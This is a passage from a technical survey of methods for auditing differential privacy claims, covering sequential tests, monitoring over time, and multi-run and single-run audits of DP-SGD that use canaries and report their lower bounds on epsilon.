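The bet that makes capital grow fastest is the likelihood ratio, which divides an outcome's true probability by its probability at the limit of the claim. An output from D multiplies the capital by 0.881/0.622, or 1.415, and one from D′ by 0.119/0.378, or 0.316. At the limit of the claim, the average factor is 0.622 × 1.415 + 0.378 × 0.316 = 1. For the broken mechanism, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

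0.881 · ln 1.415 + 0.119 · ln 0.316 ≈ 0.17

per output below 1. A capital of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so the auditor needs about 18 such outputs. They occur in 28 per cent of runs, which makes roughly 63 runs in total. Against the correct mechanism, the same bet loses 0.22 per output on the logarithmic scale, and the capital dwindles.

The number of runs adapts to the size of the fault. With the best bet against a claim of 0.5, the approximate numbers are:

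| True ε | Share of outputs below 1 that come from D | Outputs below 1 needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 18 | 63 |
| 1 | 73% | 114 | 330 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 2,600 | 6,700 |

A fixed-size test of the same share would also need 18 outputs below 1 to have at least an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the broken mechanism. But an auditor would have to know the size of the fault beforehand to choose that number.

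The best bet also depends on the size of the fault. An auditor who bets as if 99 per cent of the outputs came from D will slowly lose money even against the broken mechanism, because they lose too much on each output from D′. It is safer to split the capital among several bets. If the auditor splits it into ten equal parts and puts one on the best bet, the total reaches 20 after at most about 14 more outputs on average than if all the capital were on that bet. Alternatively, the auditor can use earlier outputs to choose each bet, as long as the bet is final before the next output arrives.

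### A kernel test that learns its bets

González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, turned this idea into a general test of approximate differential privacy. It needs no event from the auditor. Like one of DP-Auditorium's testers, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far a function's average can differ between the two sets of outputs. They first proved that an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism has an MMD of at most

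τ = √2 · (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)),

for kernels with values between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, this limit is 0.65, compared with an unreachable 1.72 in DP-Auditorium.

Each step uses one new output X from D and one new output Y from D′. The capital K changes according to

K_new = K_old · (1 + λ · [f(X) − f(Y) − τ]).

The function f is the current estimate of the function that best separates the two datasets, and λ sets the size of the bet. The algorithm chooses both using only earlier outputs. If the MMD is at most τ, the bracketed term has mean at most zero for any allowed f, so Ville's inequality applies, and its guarantee is exact for any number of runs. If the MMD exceeds τ by Δ, the expected number of steps grows at most like ln(1/Δ)/Δ² for small Δ.

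González and colleagues tested the faulty averages from the DP-Auditorium experiments on a dataset with one record and a neighbour with two. At a claimed ε of 0.01, the test detected the fault in the Laplace average that divides by the exact number of records in all 20 repetitions, after 192 steps on average. DP-Auditorium's MMD tester had missed this fault with 500,000 samples. The sequential test detected the fault in the Gaussian version in 85 per cent of repetitions, after an average of 1,139 steps. At a claimed ε of 0.1, it detected the Gaussian fault in only 5 per cent of repetitions within the limit of 5,000 steps. The test never rejected either of the two correct mechanisms.

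The abstract reports a fall from 50,000 samples to a few hundred, but early stopping accounts for only part of that saving. The new test also sets the kernel's bandwidth from the typical distance between the first 20 outputs. The bandwidth determines how close two outputs must be to count as similar. When González and colleagues fixed it at 1, the sequential test missed a Gaussian average that uses the exact number of records throughout. At ε = 0.01 the noise is hundreds of units wide, so a kernel of width 1 treats almost all outputs as unrelated. With the better bandwidth, even the old fixed-size test caught the fault every time. For the Gaussian average that only divides by the exact number, the improvement came from the sequential method itself, which caught the fault in all ten repetitions, while the fixed-size test caught it in one to five.

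The test also detected a non-private version of DP-SGD in less than one training run. The auditor could see the gradients during training, so this was not a black-box audit. At each step, the auditor compared the noisy gradient with and without a *canary*, an artificial contribution inserted to test whether it can be detected, so each step gave one pair of numbers. The test rejected a claim of ε = 0.01 per step after an average of 60 pairs and a claim of 0.1 after 75. An auditor who sees only the finished model gets one output per training run, so 60 pairs would require 120 runs.

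The auditor can test many values of ε on the same outputs and report the largest one the test rejects. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the reported bound is too high only if the test rejects the smallest candidate at or above the true ε. For the non-private DP-SGD, the lower bound was 0.43 after 250 pairs and only 0.59 after 2,500. The MMD has a fixed maximum and the limit τ approaches that maximum as ε grows, so large privacy losses are hard to measure this way.

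### Sequential tests of the trade-off curve

Kutta and colleagues test a claimed trade-off function, the curve of the smallest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate. Their auditor builds a classifier from a small first batch of outputs, keeps updating its two error rates as new outputs arrive, and reports a violation when both rates, plus a safety margin, still give a point below the claimed curve. After k runs on each dataset, the margin is

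q · s · √(ln(20 + k/M) / k),

where s is the estimated standard deviation of a single classification outcome, M is the size of the first batch, and q is a constant that depends on the permitted false-alarm rate. The margin of an ordinary test shrinks like 1/√k. The logarithm is the price of unlimited looks, and it is modest. With M = 50, its square root rises only from 1.74 at 50 runs to 2.32 at 10,000.

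The boundary comes from *Brownian motion*, the continuous random path that a long sum of independent errors resembles. The false-alarm guarantee is therefore approximate and becomes exact only as M grows, whereas Ville's inequality requires no such limit. Kutta and colleagues consider M = 50 large enough. If the auditor keeps retraining the classifier, the theory also requires the classifier to stabilize over time.

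In simulations with Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and the one-parameter version of DP-SGD, the auditor often detected false claims after a few hundred runs on each dataset. False alarms stayed at or below the intended 5 per cent. An earlier test of the whole curve had needed ten million runs to refute one of the same claims, μ = 0.5 for Gaussian noise with μ = 1. Most of this improvement comes from a better classifier threshold and narrower margins. A fixed-size test with the same improvements needed somewhat fewer runs than the sequential test, provided that the auditor was told the right number of runs to use.

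Kutta and colleagues also compared their auditor with the kernel test on averages that use the exact number of records throughout. They used only results from the test's first version. González and colleagues had also published a faster version that can place bets twice as large, and the gap between that version and the auditor is smaller. The table gives the average number of output pairs before rejection.

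| Faulty average | Kernel test, first version | Kernel test, faster version | Kutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, claimed ε = 0.01 | 331 | 106 | 81 |
| Laplace noise, claimed ε = 0.1 | 920 | 340 | 115 |
| Gaussian noise, claimed ε = 0.1 | 562 | 187 | 72 |

The difference matters more at larger ε. For these mechanisms, Kutta and colleagues estimate that the MMD falls below its limit once the claimed ε passes about 0.34 for Laplace noise and 0.43 for Gaussian noise. Above these values, the kernel test cannot reliably detect the fault, however many runs it uses. Their own auditor found violations over a wider range of ε, though more slowly. They expect kernel tests to do better when each output consists of many numbers.

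In a more realistic experiment, they trained an image classifier once with 10,000 canaries and ran the auditor on the canaries' scores one pair at a time. The training run provably satisfied μ = 1.4, and the auditor never rejected that value in 250 resampled audits. It rejected a claim of 1.1 in more than 99.5 per cent of them, using fewer than 3,000 scores per side on average, and needed only a few hundred for a claim of 0.8. Stopping early here means scoring fewer canaries, but the training run still has to finish first.

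### Mechanisms that change after release

A mechanism that passes an audit can become faulty with the next software update. The simple bet on the noisy count would be slow to detect this. After 100 outputs below 1 from the correct version, the logarithm of the capital would typically be about −22. If an update then introduced the bug, the auditor would need about 148 more such outputs to reach a capital of 20, instead of the 18 needed when starting fresh. Pooling all outputs in one average is also slow, because the earlier, sound outputs hide the new fault.

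*Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2025) spreads a small number of runs over a long period. At each time step, the monitor runs the mechanism n times on both datasets, subtracts e^ε times the hits on D′ from the hits on D, and divides the result by its standard error. A positive value suggests a violation. The monitor then computes a weighted sum of these values for every window ending at the current step, from that step alone to the entire history, and raises an alarm if the largest sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold, again set by comparison with Brownian motion, keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period near 5 per cent.

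In one example, the noise scale of a Laplace mechanism is reduced from 1 to 0.9, which raises ε from the claimed 1 to 1.11. With 750 runs per step and the event "output below 0", for true answers of 0 and 1, a single step shows a violation of only about 1.3 standard errors on average. A monitor that tested each of 100 steps separately would need 3.3 standard errors to keep the same overall false-alarm rate, so it would usually miss the change at any given step. Ten steps combined give about 4 standard errors.

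In the main experiments, the mechanism changed at step 50 of 100. Six changes were harmful, including halved Laplace noise, a switch to Gaussian noise and three faulty versions of the sparse vector technique. The monitor detected each of the six in all 100 simulations, some almost immediately. For two harmless changes, the alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. More runs per step shorten the delay. With the recommended weights, quadrupling the runs should in theory reduce the delay by a factor of about 2.5. The auditor has to fix the length of the monitoring period in advance, because the threshold depends on it.

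### Poor pairs and rare violations

All three methods require someone to choose a pair of datasets first, and the monitor also requires an event. A sequential test of the illness count can run forever without finding the bug if the pair doesn't expose it, for example because the two datasets differ only by a healthy person. The auditor can divide the starting capital among ten pairs and reject when the total reaches 20. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but it requires runs on nine more pairs and helps only if at least one of the ten exposes the bug.

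Rare violations also take many runs to detect. The mechanism that always outputs 0 on D′ outputs 1 on D only about once in 8,100 runs. Against a claim of ε = 0.5, even an auditor who stakes everything on D whenever a 1 appears multiplies the capital by only 1/0.622, or 1.61, each time. Reaching 20 takes seven such outputs, or about 113,000 runs, because the fair coin selects D only half the time. An auditor who stops after 10,000 runs will most likely have seen no 1, and the capital will be exactly 1.

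## Auditing private training with many training runs

When the mechanism is a training algorithm, every run trains a new model. Audits of noisy counts can use millions of runs, but an auditor of training can rarely do more than a few thousand, and some large models cost millions of dollars to train even once. The output is also much larger, because a model can have millions of parameters, far too many for a density estimate.

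Auditors accept the many training runs because ε is often large in private training. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was only 60 per cent at a proved ε of about 1. Getting above 80 per cent took an ε of about 8, which allows an event to be about 3,000 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. Many practitioners hope that the true ε is much smaller than the proved one.

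### DP-SGD step by step

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the training examples. The *gradient* of the loss shows how to change each parameter to raise the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, repeats five operations:

1. It draws a random batch, including each training example with a small probability q.
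2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means scaling it down to length C if it is longer than that.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. The random batches add further protection, because a given example is absent from most steps.

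The privacy analysis then has to combine the losses from all the steps. Adding up the steps' ε values gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, but more careful accounting proves an ε below 10 for the same algorithm. These proofs assume an attacker who sees the model after every step and can insert any gradient, even one that no real example would produce.

### From trained models to a lower bound

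The auditor chooses a dataset D and a canary, then trains many models on D and many on D plus the canary. The auditor usually reduces each model to a single number, its loss on the canary. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the canary, so the auditor guesses "present" when the loss is below a threshold. Any number computed from a private output is at least as private as the output, so using only the loss can weaken the bound but not invalidate it.

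The false-alarm rate α is now the share of models trained without the canary for which the auditor guesses "present", and the miss rate β is the share trained with it for which the guess is "absent". The two inequalities behind the trade-off curve of an (ε, δ) guarantee, solved for ε, give

ε ≥ max( ln((1 − β − δ)/α), ln((1 − α − δ)/β) ).

The auditor replaces both error rates with their Clopper–Pearson upper limits, and the result is a lower bound on ε.

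The number of models limits how high this bound can go, as the number of runs does for a noisy count. With 1,000 models of each kind and no mistakes, the upper limit p for each error rate solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0037 and the same ceiling of ln(0.9963/0.0037), or 5.6. For n models of each kind, the ceiling is roughly ln(n/3.7), so using ten times as many models raises it by only 2.3. Showing an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind and no wrong guesses.

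### Poisoned canaries

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this method to test how private DP-SGD is in practice. They first tried existing attacks, which gave very low bounds. One was membership inference, which guesses from a model's loss whether an ordinary record was in the training data. Another was a standard *backdoor* attack, which adds images with a white square in the corner and a wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the backdoor attack never showed an ε above 0.11, even when training clipped the gradients but added no noise.

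The backdoor fails because it relies on producing very long gradients, and clipping cuts these to the same maximum length as all other gradients. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed a canary whose gradient stands out by its direction. In a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient points along the example itself. Their attack, ClipBKD, finds the direction in which the training data vary least, places the canary along it, and gives the canary the label the model considers least likely.

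They inserted up to eight copies of the canary. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private for one record, it is kε-differentially private for k records, so they divided the measured value by k. For each audit, they trained 500 models of each kind to choose the threshold and another 500 of each kind to test it. At 99 per cent confidence, the ceiling is 4.54/k for k copies.

The table gives their results for a small neural network that tells T-shirts from trousers, with gradients clipped to length 1.

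| Proved ε | Measured ε, same starting parameters every time | Measured ε, usual random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

Each entry is the largest of four bounds, obtained with one, two, four and eight copies. Because of this selection, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 96 per cent.

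The last row shows how misleading a low value can be. Without noise, DP-SGD offers no differential privacy. With fixed starting parameters, the attack identified every model correctly and reached the ceiling, but with random ones it measured only 0.42 because the variation between starting points masked the canary's effect.

Better accounting had already lowered the proved ε by a factor of more than 1,000. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that no comparable improvement could follow, because the lower bounds on ε from their attacks were within about a factor of ten of the proved values in most cases.

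### Giving the attacker more access

A year later, in *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) asked which of the attacker's assumed powers matter. They tested six attackers, each more powerful than the last, and ran most experiments 1,000 times. The values below come from experiments with different datasets and different proved ε, so each measured ε should be compared with the proved ε beside it.

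| What the attacker can do | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Add an ordinary example and query the final model | 4 | 0.31 |
| Add a specially crafted example | – | Roughly a tenth of the proved value |
| Also see the model after every step | 2 | 0.25 |
| Also change the crafted example at every step | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a gradient directly | 1 | 0.3 |
| Also choose the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

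The attacker who inserts gradients leaves a watermark in the model. They pick the parameters that training changes least, push half of them up and half down, and later check whether the two halves have moved apart. The inserted gradient has length exactly C, the clipping threshold, so clipping doesn't shrink it.

To get from there to 3.6, the attacker removes everything that could hide the watermark. They label every example the way the untrained model already labels it, so the ordinary gradients are nearly zero. They also set the learning rate to zero, so the noise never moves the model away from that state. The guarantee covers this setup, even though nobody would train a model this way. The result shows that a better analysis can't lower the proved ε by much unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

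The value in the first row is low partly because the sample is small. That attack guessed "present" for 1.7 per cent of the models trained with the example and 0.2 per cent of those trained without it. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.1, but it rests on counts of only 17 and 2 in 1,000, so the confidence limits reduce the bound to 0.31. If the same rates held in 100,000 runs of each kind, the bound would be about 1.9, but the membership inference experiments had already taken 3,000 GPU hours.

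### Simple learners and a refuted implementation

In 2022, *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Lu, Munoz and colleagues, extended DP-Sniper's search for a revealing event to simple learners such as logistic regression. To save training runs, the framework uses the Katz-log interval, which bounds the ratio of two probabilities instead of bounding each one separately. For the counts of 17 and 2 above, this would give a lower bound of about 0.9 instead of 0.31. But the interval relies on an approximation that is doubtful for a count of 2, and its use when δ is above zero is unclear because the relevant ratio changes. Lu, Munoz and colleagues set δ to zero in their experiments.

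Earlier audits of private training mostly measured how tight a correct proof was. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used the same method to find a mistake. They audited the open-source code for backpropagation clipping, a new private training method that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. Their lower bound on ε exceeded the claimed value, and they rejected the claim with 99.9999999 per cent confidence.

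If an auditor makes no mistakes in n runs of each kind, the upper limit on each error rate is about 21/n at that confidence level, compared with 3.7/n at 95 per cent. Reaching the same limit therefore takes only about six times as many models. A very strong privacy claim is also the easiest kind to refute, because even a modest lower bound on ε will exceed the small value claimed.

### Using the shape of the noise

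Showing a large ε by counting takes many training runs because the evidence lies in rare outcomes. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoided this by relying on the mechanism's known form. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and a single number μ determines the whole trade-off curve of a Gaussian mechanism. An auditor can therefore estimate μ from common outcomes and use the formula for the curve to calculate the probabilities of rare ones.

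With upper limits ᾱ and β̄ on the two error rates, the lower bound is

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The auditor then converts μ into the ε that a Gaussian mechanism has at the chosen δ.

A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has an exact ε of 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. The best guess with equal error rates is wrong 31 per cent of the time on either dataset. After 1,000 runs on each, the upper limit for both error rates is about 34 per cent. From this limit, the usual formula gives ε ≥ 0.67, while the Gaussian formula gives μ ≥ 0.83, or ε ≥ 3.5. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues on a worst-case dataset, the usual method needed 100 million observations for a tight bound, and the Gaussian method needed about 1,000.

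They also got far more observations from each training run. Their main audit is *white-box*, so the auditor sees every noisy gradient. The canary is a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one coordinate, where it equals C. At each step, the auditor computes the noisy sum with and without this canary and reads that coordinate. After rescaling, the value is Gaussian noise around 1 with the canary and around 0 without it, much like the noisy count. A run with thousands of steps gives thousands of these values, so the audit needed two training runs instead of tens of thousands.

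These values measure the privacy of one step. If every step includes the canary, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so 400 steps with μ = 0.05 give a combined μ of 1. The rule doesn't hold when batches are random, and the auditor then needs a numerical method.

The white-box audit worked on ordinary datasets and exposed implementation bugs that earlier audits would have missed. Nasr and colleagues also rejected the 2022 framework's conclusion that leakage depends on the dataset, because with a strong enough attack they measured values close to the proved ε on several datasets.

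### A nearly tight audit from the final model

An outside auditor sees only the finished model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, made such audits much tighter by choosing the model's starting parameters. The privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so the auditor may pick the worst ones for privacy. The 2020 audit had already shown how much random starting parameters can reduce the leakage an audit detects.

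With 1,000 training records and a proved ε of 10, the measured ε was 7.21 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the values were 6.48 and 4.96. This setting still favours the attacker, because a company that trains a model normally chooses the starting parameters itself.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field. Its title lists three aims for an audit, which are to need little computation, cover the whole training process, and come close to the true ε. These aims are hard to achieve together. The 2023 audit needs only two training runs, but it measures single steps and relies on theory to combine them. Auditing the whole process as a black box with repeated training requires hundreds or thousands of models.

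### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Several of the tightest results have a statistical flaw. The auditor tries many thresholds on the final set of models, reports the one with the highest bound, and computes the confidence limits as if that threshold had been fixed in advance. Some thresholds will look good by chance, just as some events do in a StatDP search. The 2023 audit calls this "technically not valid" but follows what had become common practice. It argues that every threshold gives the same μ for a Gaussian mechanism, which is true of the exact error rates but not of rates estimated from a finite sample.

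In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ, running 10,000 audits per setting. At a nominal confidence of 95 per cent, at most 5 per cent of the bounds should exceed the true value, but up to 19.4 per cent did when the best threshold was chosen on the same data. More data made the problem worse. With μ = 2, the rate rose from 1.8 per cent at 100 samples per dataset to 8.9 per cent at 1,000 and 19.4 per cent at 10,000.

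The paper puts these audits in doubt:

- the 2023 white-box audit and the 2024 black-box audit;
- a 2025 audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, in which the attacker inserts gradients but sees only the final model;
- a Bayesian method by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues and an audit of federated learning called CANIFE, both from 2023;
- two audits that use a single training run, by Steinke and colleagues (2023) and Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025).

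The audits by Jagielski, by Tramèr, and by Lu, Munoz and their colleagues avoid the problem by using separate data to choose the threshold. The 2021 study doesn't clearly state how its thresholds were chosen.

Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several of these audits and recomputed the bounds with valid methods. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

| Audit | Proved ε | Bound with the original method | Best valid bound |
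|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The bounds shrink most when ε is small, and at a proved ε of 1 the 2023 bound nearly vanishes. Bias explains only part of this reduction, because the valid methods are also overcautious. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5 per cent of audits, although 5 per cent would have been acceptable. The best bound the data could justify therefore probably lies between the two columns.

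One valid way for an auditor to choose the threshold is to pick it on half of the models and test it on the other half, but this wastes data. Another is to use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a margin of error that holds for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 models of each kind, this margin is 0.043, so an auditor who counts errors could show an ε of only about 3.1, even with an attack that made none.

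Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a third method as the default. The auditor splits the models into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn, and tests it on the other four. The auditor then computes each of the five bounds using a fifth of the permitted error rate and reports the highest. On the 2020 audit, which was already valid, this raised the bounds by 16 to 40 per cent. The auditor has to pick the method before seeing the results, since choosing the best of several valid bounds would bring the bias back.

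Even with a valid threshold, the Gaussian formula may not apply. In the repeated 2024 audit, with 500 models of each kind, counting alone could give an ε of at most 4.9, so much of the 8.06 comes from the assumed shape of the curve. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* gives counterexamples in which the true curve is not Gaussian, either because training uses random batches or because the attacker sees only the final model. The repeated audit trained on the full dataset at every step, which avoids the problem with batches but not the one with the final model.

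### A weak attack or a loose proof?

A gap between the measured and the proved ε can mean that the attack is weak, that the proof is loose, or that the auditor trained too few models. The last cause is the easiest to check. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the 2020 audit with four copies of the canary, which lowers the highest ε a perfect attack could measure from 4.54 to about 1.1. At a proved ε of 8, the original method measured 0.94, which is so close to that limit that we can learn almost nothing about the proof from it.

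For DP-SGD against the attacker assumed in the privacy proof, the gap between the measured and proved ε came from weak attacks. Stronger attacks raised the measured ε from a small fraction of the proved value to 3.6 out of 4, while the algorithm and its guarantee stayed the same.

The proof may well be loose for real attackers, who have less power than it assumes. Hiding the intermediate models doesn't seem to help much by itself, because Cebere, Bellet and Papernot's attack still reaches 6.6 out of 8 from the final model when it can insert gradients. Limiting the attacker to inserting examples may not help much either. Nasr and colleagues expected more from an analysis with this limit, but the 2024 audit inserts an example, uses only the final model, and still reaches 8.06 out of 10 in the repeated experiment. The looseness may instead come from the protection that ordinary starting parameters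 and large, varied datasets provide, which no proof for general neural networks captures yet.

A 2026 experiment shows how much the two numbers can differ. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes a version of DP-SGD that drops the most unusual examples during training. After each pass through the data, it scores every example by a property such as the size of its gradient and removes the few highest-scoring examples in each class. The proved ε stays the same because each score depends only on the example and the privately trained model, so two neighbouring datasets still differ in at most one record after the filtering.

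Each audit used 200 models with the canary and 200 without. At a proved ε of 10, the ClipBKD canary gave a measured ε of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary DP-SGD. With the filter, both fell to 0, and test accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Wrongly labelled digits were harder to filter out, and the measured ε fell from 2.45 to 0.69. The values for ordinary DP-SGD are probably too high because they rely on the uncorrected threshold and the Gaussian formula. Without these, the gap between ordinary and filtered DP-SGD was smaller but still present.

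The researchers consider two explanations plausible. The filtered algorithm may be more private than its proof guarantees, or the filter may just be removing examples like the known canaries. In the second case, an attacker who finds a less conspicuous canary could still succeed, which would be consistent with the guarantee.

Auditors can test an attack by running it on a version of the training known to have poor privacy. In the 2020 audit, the attack with random starting parameters measured an ε of only 0.42 on a model trained without noise, so its value of 0.20 at a proved ε of 4 is not evidence of good privacy. An attack that passes this test can still underestimate the privacy loss. With fixed starting parameters, the same attack was perfect without noise but measured only 0.75 at a proved ε of 4, and later attacks came much closer to the proved value.

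## Auditing private training with a single run

To avoid training hundreds of models, some researchers tested many canaries on one model. They analysed the guesses as if each came from a separate run, with no proof that this was valid. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proved that it is valid if a separate coin flip decides whether each canary is included.

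### One model, many coin flips

The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. Heads puts the canary into the training data, and tails leaves it out.
2. The auditor trains one model on the included canaries, usually together with ordinary examples.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score that should be high if the model was trained on it. In a black-box audit, this is the negative of the final model's loss on the canary. In a white-box audit, it measures how far the parameters moved, over all the steps, in the direction in which the canary would have pushed them.
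4. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts how many of the r guesses are right.

The only drawback of abstaining is a smaller sample. A guess about a canary with a middling score is close to chance, so it would lower the success rate.

### Why the guesses can share a model

The differential privacy guarantee weakens from ε to mε when m records change, so it is useless for analyzing 1,000 canaries together. Steinke and colleagues avoid this by analyzing the coin flips that decide whether each canary is included one at a time.

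Take pure privacy first. Suppose someone has seen the trained model w and has learned the first few coins. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next coin was heads:

Pr[heads | w, earlier coins] = L_in / (L_in + L_out).

Here L_in and L_out are the probabilities of getting the model w with and without this canary, averaged over the coins still unknown. The two cases differ in a single record, so L_in is at most e^ε times L_out. The probability of heads is therefore at most

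e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and the same limit applies to tails. No guess about this coin can be right with a higher probability.

The limit holds whatever the earlier coins were, so earlier right guesses cannot raise the next guess's chance of success above it. The full version of the paper proves, by adding the guesses one at a time, that the auditor is no more likely to get v or more right than to see v or more heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the limit. This holds even though the guesses may depend on one another through the model. A mechanism that publishes each coin correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), independently of the others, reaches the limit exactly.

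Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. Taken at face value, a success rate of 0.90 corresponds to an ε of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.2. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 0.836, so with 95 per cent confidence

ε ≥ ln(0.836 / 0.164) ≈ 1.6.

If all 100 guesses were correct, the lower bound on ε would be 3.5. For r guesses, all correct, the bound is roughly ln(r/3), so showing that ε is at least 8 takes about 8,900 canaries in one model. An audit with repeated training would need about 11,000 models of each kind.

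### What δ adds

With δ above zero, some rare outputs may reveal a coin outright. Let B be the number of heads in the r independent tosses. The chance of at least v right guesses is then at most

Pr[B ≥ v] + δ·m·α, where α is the largest value of (2/i) · Pr[v − i ≤ B < v] for i from 1 to m.

The extra term is at most 2mδ. In the example with 100 canaries, a δ of 10^−5 raises the error rate from 5 per cent to at most 5.2 per cent.

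The effect of δ matters more with many canaries. With 100,000 canaries and the same δ, the proof has to allow for an average of two revealed coins per run. That average could come from 40 revealed coins in one run out of 20 and none in the others. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence cannot ignore something that happens in 5 per cent of runs. Real training algorithms presumably don't behave like this, but Steinke and colleagues see no general way to rule it out.

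They also show that the lower bound on ε can be loose for Gaussian noise. In their example, each of 100,000 canaries has its own output, equal to +1 if the canary is included and −1 if it is excluded, plus noise with standard deviation 2. The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 10^−5, but the best lower bound is 2.675, obtained with 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

The δ term explains only a little of this gap, since the same counts would give about 2.8 without it. Most of the gap arises because few canaries provide strong evidence. An output of x changes the log odds of "in" against "out" by x/2, so odds of e^4.38 require an output above 8.76 or below −8.76. Only about five of the 100,000 canaries produce an output that extreme. The auditor needs many more guesses than that for any statistical confidence, and the extra guesses rest on weaker evidence.

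### Results for DP-SGD

Steinke and colleagues audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. In the white-box audit, they used the same one-coordinate gradients as Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audit, with a different coordinate for each canary.

| Proved ε | White-box lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 78 per cent to 76 per cent at a proved ε of 8.

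The bounds are somewhat too favourable because they come from trying several numbers of guesses and reporting the best result, which is a form of the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues describe. Steinke and colleagues acknowledged the problem, called it minor, and extended their theorem to cover choosing the number of guesses this way.

In the black-box audit, the auditor can only add images, either ordinary or wrongly labelled, and sees only the final model. Steinke and colleagues plotted the audit's lower bounds on ε for proved values of ε from 1 to 8 and found them very sensitive to the number of canaries. The auditor has too few guesses if there are too few canaries, and the model may not have the capacity to memorize them all if there are too many. Adding 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary training images made the black-box bounds significantly looser, whereas ordinary data made no difference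 to the white-box audit. They could not tell whether the model really was more private in this setting or the attack was weak.

Better canaries have helped only modestly so far. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designs canary images with an optimizer and reports black-box bounds of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 for several classifiers trained privately from scratch. These images beat earlier canaries mainly when the proved ε was large.

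### Interference and other limits of one run

An audit with a single run can miss a serious privacy leak. Suppose an auditor takes 100 patients as canaries and includes each one by a coin flip. The mechanism is the noisy count with the noise removed, so it releases the exact number of patients included and its true ε is infinite. The auditor's best strategy is to guess "in" for everyone if the count is above 50 and "out" for everyone if it is below. On average, 54 of the 100 guesses will be right, which gives a lower bound of zero on ε. If there were only one canary and the other 99 people were known, the count would always reveal whether that canary was included.

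In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett use *interference* to describe how the canaries in a one-run audit obscure one another's effects. Differential privacy protects a person even from someone who knows all the other records, but a one-run auditor randomizes all the canaries at once, so it cannot subtract the effects of the others when guessing one. Their extreme example releases only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, but a one-run auditor does no better than chance when there are more than two random bits.

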